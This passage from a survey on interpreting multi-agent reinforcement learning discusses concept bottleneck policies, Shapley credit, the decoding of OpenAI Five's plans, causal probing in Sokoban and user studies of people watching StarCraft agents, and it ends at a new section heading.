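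In the second study, 21 people used written explanations to predict what four robots would do in a rescue scenario. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three kinds of query, with very large standardized effects (2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what"). They also rated these explanations higher on all seven measures. However, the questions favoured the new method. One asked participants to select every task that could come next, and another offered "maybe" as an answer. The baseline listed only conditions that were certain, so its readers lacked some of the information they needed.

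### Policies that act through named concepts

A diagram of task order doesn't show whether one agent's choice depended on what another was doing. Grupen tests this with concept bottleneck policies. These networks first estimate a set of named concepts, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup, and then choose an action from those estimates alone:

$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\,\cdot \mid \hat c_i).$$

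The simulator supplies the true value of each concept during training. The training loss is $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$, where $L_{\text{RL}}$ rewards good play, $L_C$ penalizes wrong estimates of the concepts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_C$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the agents could earn as much reward as ordinary agents, but their rewards fell when $\lambda$ was higher.

The bottleneck, unlike a probe, is part of the calculation that produces the action, so a researcher can overwrite one estimate during play and measure how much reward the team loses. If overwriting all of an agent's estimates about its teammate makes no difference, the agent wasn't relying on that information.

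Grupen applied this test to pairs of agents cooking tomato soup in a kitchen with duplicate ingredients and tools. In one pair, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting their estimates of each other made the reward collapse. A second pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change had no effect. In another kitchen, where the agents had to pass items across a counter that divided them, the change reduced the reward almost to zero for every trained pair.

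In a pair of agents that coordinated, Grupen then overwrote the estimates one at a time. Performance dropped only when the overwritten estimate was the direction the teammate was facing. The drop could have occurred just because the new value was unfamiliar to the network, so Grupen repeated the test with directions the teammate often faced and got the same result. Agents retrained without this concept came to depend on whether the teammate had soup. The test thus showed that the pair relied on a narrow cue, which might fail with a new partner.

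Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself can reveal whether that agent is idle. If the agent does useful work, losing track of its own position should hurt the team. The reward fell sharply when both agents were contributing, slightly when only one was productive but they shared a workspace, and not at all when one agent never moved. The test could wrongly classify the holder in the door example as idle, because the reward would stay the same if the holder kept standing on the plate after the change.

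The test for coordination also does not detect every kind of teamwork. Overwriting shows which information an agent depends on during play, but the pursuers with fixed roles had learned in training to complement each other and had no information about each other to overwrite.

The method can also correct a false impression of cooperation. In Clean Up, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together across interventions, so they seemed to be coordinating. Grupen compared the effects of overwriting every concept and found no direct link between the two agents. Agent 1 was relying on agent 4, which cleaned the river, to decide when to go for apples. When agent 1 lacked good estimates of the pollution or of agent 4's direction, it collided with agent 2.

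*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar tests in two-against-two games of tag. Forcing a concept called "Range" to 1 made an agent much more likely to try to tag. Forcing both teammates to have the same "Target" lowered their win rate, which suggests the team benefited when each agent predicted its own target.

These explanations depend on the researcher choosing the right concepts in advance. A network can also encode extra information in the exact numbers it gives for a concept. To check for this in Clean Up, Grupen replaced every estimate with the true value. Reward fell slightly, so the agents may have been using a little of this extra information. The agents saw only a five-by-five area and had no memory, so they could not use earlier sightings to make estimates about a teammate outside that area. A bottleneck has to be part of the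 network from the start of training, so it can't explain an existing system such as OpenAI Five.

### Dividing the credit

Someone might also want to know how much each member contributed to the team's reward. If either agent in the door example stops doing its part, the team loses all 10 points. Crediting each agent with that loss would assign 20 points in total, but the treasure is worth only 10.

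Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the agents to the team one at a time. Each agent gets credit for the increase in reward when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full team of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the reward that the group $S$ earns by itself. If the holder joins first, it adds 0 and the walker then adds 10. In the other order, the walker adds 0 and the holder adds 10. Each is therefore credited with 5, and the credits add up to the team's reward.

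The calculation needs a value for every possible group of agents, and a team of 27 has about 134 million groups. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* that the amount of computation is a particular problem for large teams.

A researcher also has to decide what it means for an agent to be absent. Deleting the agent changes what its teammates see. Leaving it motionless keeps it in view, but it may still block a path or draw enemy fire. Making it act randomly could hinder its teammates.

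Suppose the walker could also collect 4 points from a nearby shelf, but has learned to do so only when it can see a teammate. If the researcher deletes the holder, the walker earns nothing alone, and the credits stay at 5 each. If the researcher instead leaves a motionless holder in view, the walker earns 4 alone. Its credit rises to $(4 + 10)/2 = 7$, and the holder's falls to $(0 + 6)/2 = 3$. The joint policy and the full team's reward are the same in both cases. Deleting the holder removes its work and also puts the walker in a situation it may never have encountered in training. The Shapley value can't separate these two effects.

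### Finding the important agent at each moment

Chen and colleagues avoid comparing every group and ask which agents could act at random without affecting the result. They train a second set of policies, one for each team member, to decide at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. Training aims to keep the team's expected reward close to its original value,

$$\min_\theta \left|J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta)\right|,$$

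and adds a bonus for every action replaced. Here $J(\pi)$ is the original team's expected reward and $J(\pi^\theta)$ is its reward with the replacements. An agent that the method rarely replaces is important at that moment. Every agent stays in the game, so its teammates can still see it, but the score measures the harm done by random behaviour and not by absence.

Three of the seven test tasks came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each learned agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. In a battle of 27 units against 30, the method picked out units on the edges of the team, whose role would not show up in a count of hits. These units spread out into a half-circle around the enemy, which let more of the team fire at once and divided the enemy's fire.

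To check the scores, the researchers randomized the most important agent's action at each step and compared the change in reward with the change from randomizing an agent picked at random. Their method had a larger effect than three alternatives on all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. The method was trained on the same kind of randomization, which gives it an advantage in this check.

Two further tests are more independent. In one, the researchers added noise to the chosen agent's observations. In the other, they replaced the agent's action with the one taken after a similar observation in a high-reward game. The table shows the average change in team reward for the StarCraft tasks, next to the largest change in the same direction from any alternative.

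| Battle | Noise: Chen and colleagues | Noise: best alternative | Replacement: Chen and colleagues | Replacement: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 identical units | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| 9 mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| 27 units against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |

The noise results are good evidence that the method finds agents whose decisions matter. The advantage was smaller in the replacement test, and in the eight-unit battle it was well within the reported variation.

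Chen and colleagues also showed marked replays to 36 people. Of these, 75% thought the method's choices matched their intuition better, and 58% thought it helped identify flaws in the team's strategy. Participants didn't have to predict what the team would do, so the study measured preference rather than understanding.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) has several agents share, during training, what they learn about critical moments, but its results are hard to rely on. Each agent acts in its own copy of the game, so it is hard to see how one agent's action affects another. Some of the comparison methods' scores are also identical in all four games in the main results. The paper treats a larger drop in reward as evidence of a better explanation and lists the largest drops for its own method, but then describes them as the smallest.

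### Rules and strategies

A decision tree, like the one that imitated the poker solver, can also give each team member an explicit rule, such as "if the door is open, go through it; otherwise wait". Boggess and colleagues cite MAVIPER, a 2022 method by Milani and colleagues that learns such trees for several agents. The rule is the agent's actual policy if the tree controls the agent, but if the tree only imitates a neural network, the rule may not always match what the network does.

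Small errors compound in a team. Suppose each tree in the door example copies its network's choice 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both agents then act correctly 81% of the time, and the expected reward falls from 10 to 8.1. With 27 agents and trees that are 99% accurate, the whole team would match the original at only 76% of steps. Measuring accuracy one agent at a time can therefore make a set of trees look closer to the joint policy than it is. Even if every tree were perfect, the reader would still have to work out how the rules fit together.

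*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) instead summarizes what a whole StarCraft team does over time. Its program stores the team's actions in a memory model that groups similar events, then divides the game into intervals, keeps the significant actions and removes repeats. In one scenario, four siege tanks had to defeat the enemy and reach a target via eight strategic points. The program reduced a winning game of 254 steps to 26 lines. The lines show, for example, that at least two tanks moved north from step 37 to 48, and that the team then attacked enemies 1, 2, 0 and 3 in turn.

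A reader can follow the battle from this summary, but it doesn't explain why the tanks attacked enemy 1 first. They may have chosen the nearest target, the weakest one or the one a teammate was already attacking. The summary would look the same in each case.

Wai and colleagues asked people to watch games with and without explanations and rate the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67% for a simple battle between four tanks and four enemies, and 83.33% for the longer scenario. They don't report how many people took part, and they didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the tanks' behaviour.

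### Different answers about the same team

These methods explain different things, and their results can seem to conflict. Suppose the door team gains a spare holder. It waits beside the plate and steps onto it immediately if the first holder leaves. The walker's policy is to go through the door whenever it sees that the door is open.

| What the method explains | Answer for this team |
|---|---|
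| Order of tasks | The first holder presses the plate before the walker collects the treasure. The spare completes no task. |
| Dependence on information | The walker uses its estimate of the door, not its estimates of the holders. |
| Shapley credit | The walker gets 6.67 and each holder gets 1.67. |
| Effect of one agent acting at random | Almost none for either holder, because the other can cover the plate. Large for the walker. |
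| Rule for the walker | "If the door is open, go through it." |

An agent's Shapley credit is the average of what it adds to the team's reward over the six orders in which the three agents can join. The walker adds 10 points unless it joins first, so it gets two-thirds of the reward. A holder adds 10 points only if it joins after the walker and before the other holder, which happens in one of the six orders, so each holder gets one-sixth.

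The walker can't reach the treasure unless one of the two holders keeps the door open. Randomizing one holder's actions at a time makes both look unimportant, because the other can still hold the door, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the team needs neither. Randomizing both at once would reveal that it needs at least one. Overwriting the walker's estimates of the holders would not reveal this, because the walker looks only at the door.

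## Reading plans from OpenAI Five in Dota 2

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in OpenAI Five's memory because the system has no concept bottleneck to read. They trained small networks to predict future events from that memory and concluded that OpenAI Five planned objectives, such as destroying a tower, 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Whether accurate predictions support this conclusion depends on what counts as a plan.

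### Plans, habits and forecasts

In Dota 2, each player controls one character, called a hero. Suppose one of OpenAI Five's heroes walks towards an enemy tower and attacks it a minute later. This may be a habit, such as going to the nearest tower after winning a fight. In that case, the policy chooses the next action directly from its record, without representing any later ones.

The network may also contain a forecast that the tower will fall. A forecast can be accurate without affecting where the hero goes.

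A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent is planning if it forms such sequences, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence its actions. The agent doesn't need a separate model of the game to make these predictions.

A researcher could distinguish the three cases by finding where the network represents the hero's target and changing that representation from the top tower to the middle one.

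| What the network contains | Result of changing the target |
|---|---|
| Only a habit | There is no target to change. |
| A forecast that it doesn't use | The hero still walks to the top tower. |
| A plan | The hero walks to the middle tower. |

### Why Dota 2 is hard to interpret

A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, which usually takes about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second and about 20,000 in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. Berner and colleagues report that the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, depending on the hero. The policy outputs small actions, such as moving or attacking a unit, and never a subgoal like "destroy the top tower", so a researcher has to infer any subgoal from thousands of these actions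 or from the network's activations.

Any intentions the team may have are also spread over five copies of the same network, each controlling one hero. The copies receive nearly identical observations, plus an input identifying the hero each one controls. They pool some of their processed observations, but each has its own memory. A joint attack could therefore come from a plan held in all five memories, or from five copies responding to the same situation in compatible ways.

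Fog hides most of the map, so an attack may also depend on where the network estimates unseen enemies are. Some behaviour that looks planned isn't learned. For example, a hero that seems to be saving gold for an expensive item is following a purchase sequence that the developers wrote by hand.

The training objective doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI Five learned from stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, but it discounted future rewards very slowly. Berner and colleagues measure this with the horizon

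$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the time per step and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. With the value that Raiman and colleagues give, $\gamma = 1 - 1/6300$, the horizon is 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and found that further training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes made it win more often. But an agent can learn a habit because it pays off ten minutes later. The finished network doesn't have to look ten minutes ahead to follow it.

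### Decoding future events

OpenAI Five's network is mainly an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Raiman and colleagues reasoned that this hidden state should contain information about plans, because it was one of the few ways the agent could keep its actions consistent over long periods. To read this information, they trained hidden-state decoders, small nonlinear networks that are similar to the probes described earlier but predict future events.

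One decoder predicted whether the hero would destroy a particular enemy building, and another whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's own. Others predicted where the hero would go, how much gold it would collect, and whether it would soon kill or die. Training these decoders did not change the agent. Another decoder estimated the probability of winning, and in OpenAI Five itself it sent a very weak training signal back to the agent.

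For an event such as a tower's fall, the decoder learned to match the label

$$y_t = \max(g\,y_{t+1},\ x_t), \qquad g = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900},$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks slightly with every step further back. If the decay applies once per decision, an event 60 seconds away is 450 steps away and has the label $g^{450} \approx 0.61$. At 30 seconds the label is about 0.78, and at 90 seconds about 0.47.

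The output therefore reflects both how likely the tower is to fall and how soon, so it is not a probability. A decoder should output 0.61 if the tower is certain to fall in 60 seconds, but also if it has a 78% chance of falling in 30 seconds and otherwise no chance of falling soon ($0.78 \times 0.78 \approx 0.61$).

The labels also had to reach beyond the available data. OpenAI Five's training system processed each game in slices of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds, without waiting for the game to finish. If a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins, the slice ends 26 seconds too early to show it. Raiman and colleagues filled the gap with the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice:

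1. At the end of the slice, the tower's fall is 194 steps away, so an accurate decoder outputs $g^{194} \approx 0.81$.
2. The label rule carries this value back through the slice's 256 steps, multiplying it by $g^{256} \approx 0.75$.
3. The label at the start is $0.75 \times 0.81 \approx 0.61$, the same as if the whole game had been available.

If the decoder wrongly outputs 0.40 at the end of the slice, the label at the start falls to 0.30. The decoder therefore has to become accurate over short periods before its labels for longer periods are reliable. Raiman and colleagues could have avoided this by using complete saved games, but they worried that the decoders would then generalize poorly or fail to capture how the agent reconsidered an initial plan.

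### How well the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues scored the predictions by using thresholds to turn each output into a yes or no. They chose the thresholds on 4,000 games and tested the decoders on 1,000 other self-play games. They did this for versions of the agent from the start of training to the end, at version 56,000.

Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end of training. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because the team's own attacks depend mostly on what the five copies are about to do, while predicting the enemy's attacks takes more knowledge of the game. The paper also doesn't say whether all versions were tested on the same games. If each version was tested on games it played itself, some versions may have had games that were easier to predict.

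The researchers also recorded how long before each event the decoder first predicted it correctly. Later versions gave earlier warnings, which is the basis for the claim of 30 to 90 seconds. (The abstract's wording, "minutes", is looser.) This measure has a weakness, because a decoder that often raises false alarms will sometimes make an early prediction that happens to be right. False alarms lower the overall F1 score, but the researchers don't report separate scores for predictions made a minute or more ahead.

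### The matches against OG

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. Raiman and colleagues replayed both games with the decoders' predictions drawn on the map as lines from each hero to any building it was likely to attack within about a minute.

About 18 minutes into the first game, the lines pointed to the enemy towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the lines also pointed to towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked the base towers 29 seconds later.

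In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team reached it 27 seconds later, and the predictions extended to a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

The predictions of kills and deaths could help a viewer tell attack from retreat. In one sequence, the predicted chance of death rose as enemies chased a hero and fell as the hero escaped towards its base. In another, the predicted chance of a kill rose as two heroes closed in on an opponent. Some predictions were wrong, which Raiman and colleagues attribute to hidden information and unpredictable enemies.

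### Plan or forecast

A habit alone could make these predictions possible. Suppose the agent always goes to the nearest tower after winning a fight. Its hidden state encodes the win, and the decoder learns that a tower usually falls within the next minute. The decoder can then predict the attack well in advance, even though the network represents only the fight.

The future may also be predictable from the visible game state alone. OpenAI Five's observations include the positions and health of visible units, and anyone who sees five healthy heroes approaching an undefended tower can guess that they will attack it. Comparison with a decoder trained on recent observations would show how much the hidden state adds, but Raiman and colleagues don't report one. They do compare trained versions of the network with an untrained one, which shows that training made the future easier to predict from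 the hidden state, but not whether the network had learned to plan or to keep track of useful facts.

A successful prediction isn't enough to identify an intention. The clearest evidence is that the same method could also predict when opponents would destroy OpenAI Five's buildings, which OpenAI Five can't intend.

The estimates of who would win support the same point. Raiman and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch and replayed the first OG game through versions of it. Its estimates gradually approached those of the agent that had played. Two separately trained agents should give similar estimates if those estimates reflect the state of the game.

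The abandoned attack in the second game fits either reading, since the agent may have dropped a plan when the defender appeared, or the network may have lowered its estimate of the tower's chance of falling. An attack from the first game separates these possibilities a little better. Two of OpenAI Five's heroes began attacking a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. Human players chased them away and the predictions fell to zero, but computer-controlled units on their side destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoders had evidently picked up something about what the two heroes would do, not just whether the tower would fall. That could still be a forecast of their behaviour rather than a plan, since heroes won't attack a tower while they are fleeing.

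Raiman and colleagues did not report an intervention. One test would be to change the hidden state until the decoders predicted an attack on a different tower, and see whether the heroes went there. Another would be to erase the hidden state in the middle of an attack. If the heroes carried on, their positions near the tower were enough to keep the attack going without a remembered plan. If they stopped, the result would be less clear, since erasing the hidden state might disrupt everything else they did.

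A good forecast is enough for some purposes. After the matches, human players joined OpenAI Five's agents in a cooperative game, and Raiman and colleagues report that the agents could communicate aspects of their plans to these teammates. A player who learns that a hero will probably attack the top tower can go and help without knowing what produced the prediction. The source of the prediction matters more to someone who wants to know why the hero is going there or how to redirect it.

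### Causal evidence from Sokoban

Bush and colleagues ran the missing kind of test in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent learned from reward alone, and its network had no separate model of the game. Each of the network's three layers stored 32 numbers for every square of the board and updated them three times per move.

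The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Even when the probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question, they did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself.

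The decoded moves joined into routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. During those steps, the decoded routes became better predictions of what the agent eventually did. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's own calculations.

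The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for these interventions and for random changes of similar size, in 200 levels of each kind.

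| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these changes must have worked quite often, but the probe's directions were much more reliable. The researchers marked only the first move of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. This suggests that they did more than block the short route, although they repeated the "never" change at every step. In their examples, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route, including squares where they had not intervened.

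In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban network computes its plans. Certain activations store the direction the agent will push a box from each square. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the goal. At an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along the path and removes its last few steps, so another route can replace it. This explains how the network forms and revises a plan, which probes alone can't do.

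### What would be harder in Dota 2

Sokoban has one player, shows the whole board and contains no chance events. Each of these makes the evidence easier to collect.

In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues labelled each square with what the agent later did there. But when information is hidden, a plan may depend on what the agent discovers, as in "attack the top tower, but retreat if more than two defenders appear". Each game shows only one branch of such a plan. If the defenders appear, the label records that no attack took place, even though the agent may have been planning one. Researchers would need to replay the same position many times with different hidden enemies to recover the other branches.

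It would also be harder to show that the agent evaluates its plans. When an agent changes its route on a fixed Sokoban board, the change reflects further calculation, but a Dota 2 agent may change course because it has just seen an enemy. Making the agent stand still wouldn't help, because the other players would keep moving. Researchers could freeze the game and feed the network the same observation repeatedly, but the network never encountered that in training and might respond badly.

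An intervention would also have to account for the hero's teammates. If a researcher changed one hero's target to the middle tower, the hero would next observe its four teammates heading for the top and might go back to join them. The intervention would then fail even if the hero had been following a plan. Researchers could change all five heroes' hidden states to test for a shared plan, or change only one to test how far that hero adjusts to its teammates.

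A successful intervention might give the heroes a new target, or it might alter the network's estimate of where the hidden enemies are, making the middle tower look undefended. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by decoding the estimated enemy positions before and after the intervention. If the estimates stayed the same while the heroes changed course, that would be better evidence of a plan.

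The two-agent corridor experiment described earlier was a small step in this direction, but its interventions did not redirect the agent.

### Later work on team games

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability in this field as "anecdotal". They argue that researchers should study trained teams with methods such as changing activations, because redesigning the networks is often impractical. They also warn that such methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that the field lacks reliable ways to evaluate them.

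Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) report interventions in a team game closer to Dota 2, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in *Escaping Local Views*. They gave each agent 16 concept slots whose meanings were learned during training, then labelled 11 of them by the part of the agent's observation each slot did most to reconstruct. In a battle of three units against five, they forced one slot at a time to stay off or on. Without interference, the team won every game. The table shows some of the results, each based on 10 games.

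| Label of the slot | Games won with slot off | Games won with slot on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Some slots clearly matter to the team's play. The teammate slots had only a small effect, but the agents may still have taken each other into account, because each agent's decision also uses a summary of the whole team's slots.

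Sun and colleagues measured only whether the team still won. A lower win rate could mean that the agents pursued a different aim or that the change had disrupted their networks, and the researchers did not compare their changes with random ones of the same size. Most of the slots also describe the current situation, such as an enemy's position, rather than what the agent will do next. To find a plan, a researcher would have to predict which enemy the team would attack after a particular change, then check whether the team attacked that enemy.

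## What people understand when they watch StarCraft agents

Raiman and colleagues drew OpenAI Five's predicted attacks on a map. This kind of display gives viewers more information but doesn't guarantee that they understand the agent. Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict its next action, say when it will fail, or judge whether it won for a good reason. A person may be able to do only one of these. For example, a viewer who knows that an agent always attacks the weakest enemy can predict it well without noticing that an opponent could use a weak unit as bait.

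People can find an explanation clear and satisfying without getting better at predicting what the agent will do. Several of the user studies described earlier asked only for ratings or preferences, so they measured satisfaction rather than understanding.

Predictions also need careful scoring when an agent plays a mixed strategy. Suppose an agent in Kuhn poker bets with a Jack 20% of the time and otherwise checks. A person who knows this can predict its action with a Jack correctly at most 80% of the time, by always answering "check". A person who wrongly thinks it never bluffs gets the same score. Asking for the probability of a bet distinguishes them, because the first person's average squared error is 0.16 and the second's is 0.20.

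The studies below all come from Oregon State University and date from 2017 to 2022. The earliest ones used games between human professionals.

### What experienced players missed

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) asked 20 students to assess a StarCraft II agent from a 16-minute replay. All had played the game for at least 10 hours, and none studied computer science. They worked in pairs so they would discuss what they saw. They could pause, rewind, move around the map and open lists of each player's units and buildings.

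Both players were professionals in a tournament, but the researchers told the students that one was an AI with some flaws. They did this because they could not find a program that played well enough. The results therefore show how people investigate what they believe is an agent, not how well they understand a trained network.

The ten pairs wrote down a total of 228 events they thought were critical to the outcome. Eight pairs listed new bases, which bring in extra resources, but only one pair listed all eight that the players built. The researchers traced nine of the omissions to a distraction, which in eight cases was a fight or the threat of one. Some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects on the map.

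The students also stopped listing scouting once the fighting began, although the players kept scouting and one student had called it "critical". Scouting changes what a player knows, so a viewer who stops following it can no longer tell what information a later decision was based on.

Part of the problem was that finding information took too much effort. One pair visited seven places to find out whether a player was building anything new, which they could have seen in a menu with two clicks. The pairs took 34 minutes on average, and the slowest took 61. Pairs that kept pace with the replay had to ignore many events, while pairs that rewound it had more to keep track of.

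The students asked each other 202 questions. Of these, 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why a player did or didn't do something. About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected. But two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the proportions mostly reflect four people.

Penney and colleagues did not ask the students to predict anything. A pair might also have noticed a new base and chosen not to record it, though most pairs that listed any bases listed at least six.

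### What commentators explain and where they look

In *How the Experts Do It* (2018), Dodge, Penney and colleagues analysed 1,024 explanations by 16 professional StarCraft commentators, who worked in pairs on ten tournament games. The table shows which questions the explanations answered. Some answered more than one.

| Question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
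| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Fewer than 3% of the explanations gave a reason for a player's action, whereas about 19% of participants in an earlier study of other software wanted to know why. Dodge and colleagues suggest that an expert audience may seldom be surprised, or that live commentators may not have time to connect an action with earlier events. Their data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

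In one of the rare "why" explanations, the commentator said a player would build air defences after seeing the opponent's first two flying units. This is the right form for an explanation under hidden information because it names something the player had observed.

Most of what the commentators looked at was not available to either player. They saw the whole map by default and nearly always kept open a list of everything both players were building. When a battle seemed likely, they often switched to a list of all units, including those the opponent had not seen. They rarely looked at summaries such as the number of units lost.

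The commentators could also switch to the view of a single player. They did this 36 times, 29 times to check what a scout had found, but four of the ten pairs did it only once in a whole game. Even with full visibility, one pair was watching a battle when a player lost a base elsewhere, and noticed the loss only afterwards.

*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) compared the students with professional commentators on the same replay. The commentators made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after the students had largely stopped listing it. The students knew how to check what a player could see, since 15 of their 62 recorded changes of view were to a single player's view. They seem to have lost track of scouting because the fighting distracted them.

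### Experts on AlphaStar

The same article describes how commentators and a professional player, MaNa, tried to understand AlphaStar. It had beaten MaNa and another professional, TLO, 5–0 each. MaNa then won an exhibition game after DeepMind made AlphaStar control its units more like a human.

The experts were puzzled that AlphaStar seldom built a wall, a row of buildings that blocks the entrance to a base and keeps out early raiders. When it did build one in MaNa's third game, he complained that he couldn't see any tendencies in its play. Penney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had used five different network configurations, so MaNa may have been looking for consistent habits in games played by different agents, a problem that knowing more about StarCraft would not have solved.

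AlphaStar built a wall in the exhibition game. A commentator suggested that it had learned to do so in self-play, after other copies raided bases that had no walls. This is plausible, but viewers can't tell from the game whether it is true. A researcher would have to check the training record or retrain the agent without those raids.

The commentators considered walls the best way to play, yet AlphaStar kept winning without them. Dodge and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 experienced players rated StarCraft programs and their ranking differed from the one based on wins. The players gave more weight to the quality of decisions, and some programs may have won by methods that worked only against other programs. Experts may therefore be right to criticize a particular decision by an agent that wins often, though an unusual decision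 doesn't prove that the agent played badly.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested people's understanding of an agent in a controlled experiment. They built a simple strategy game so that every participant would consider the same 14 decisions. At each decision, the agent must attack one of the map's four quarters. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its allies suffer damage.

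The agent estimates the future reward from each action separately for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and adds the estimates together:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c=1}^{6} Q_c(s,a).$$

For each action, the agent adds up six reward estimates, then chooses the action with the highest total. Reward bars show the estimates that the agent actually uses to choose. Saliency maps show how much each estimate would change if an object on the game map were different, for example if an enemy became an ally.

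The researchers recruited 124 people with no training in AI and divided them into four groups, which received reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each decision, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers rated the accuracy of each description to produce a mental-model score.

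Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw neither ($p = 0.005$). When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't ($p = 0.012$). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker ($p = 0.086$).

The reward bars revealed at least one fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging allies even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

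Some of the improvement may have come from people repeating what the display showed. Descriptions earned credit for saying that the agent tried to maximize its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars.

The explanations did not produce a similar improvement in prediction. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group got better over time:

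- At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.
- At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.
- At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Anderson and colleagues think the group with both explanations had too much to process. At one decision, people in the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

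The 2026 study of robot teams described earlier found that explanations can improve prediction, but this seems to depend on whether they contain the information the task requires. The Diplomacy study from the same year suggests that ratings are a poor way to tell whether they do.

The participants in the 2019 experiment could see every input the agent received. They never had to work out what was hidden from the agent, so the results may not carry over to a game with fog of war.

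### After-action reviews and a search tree

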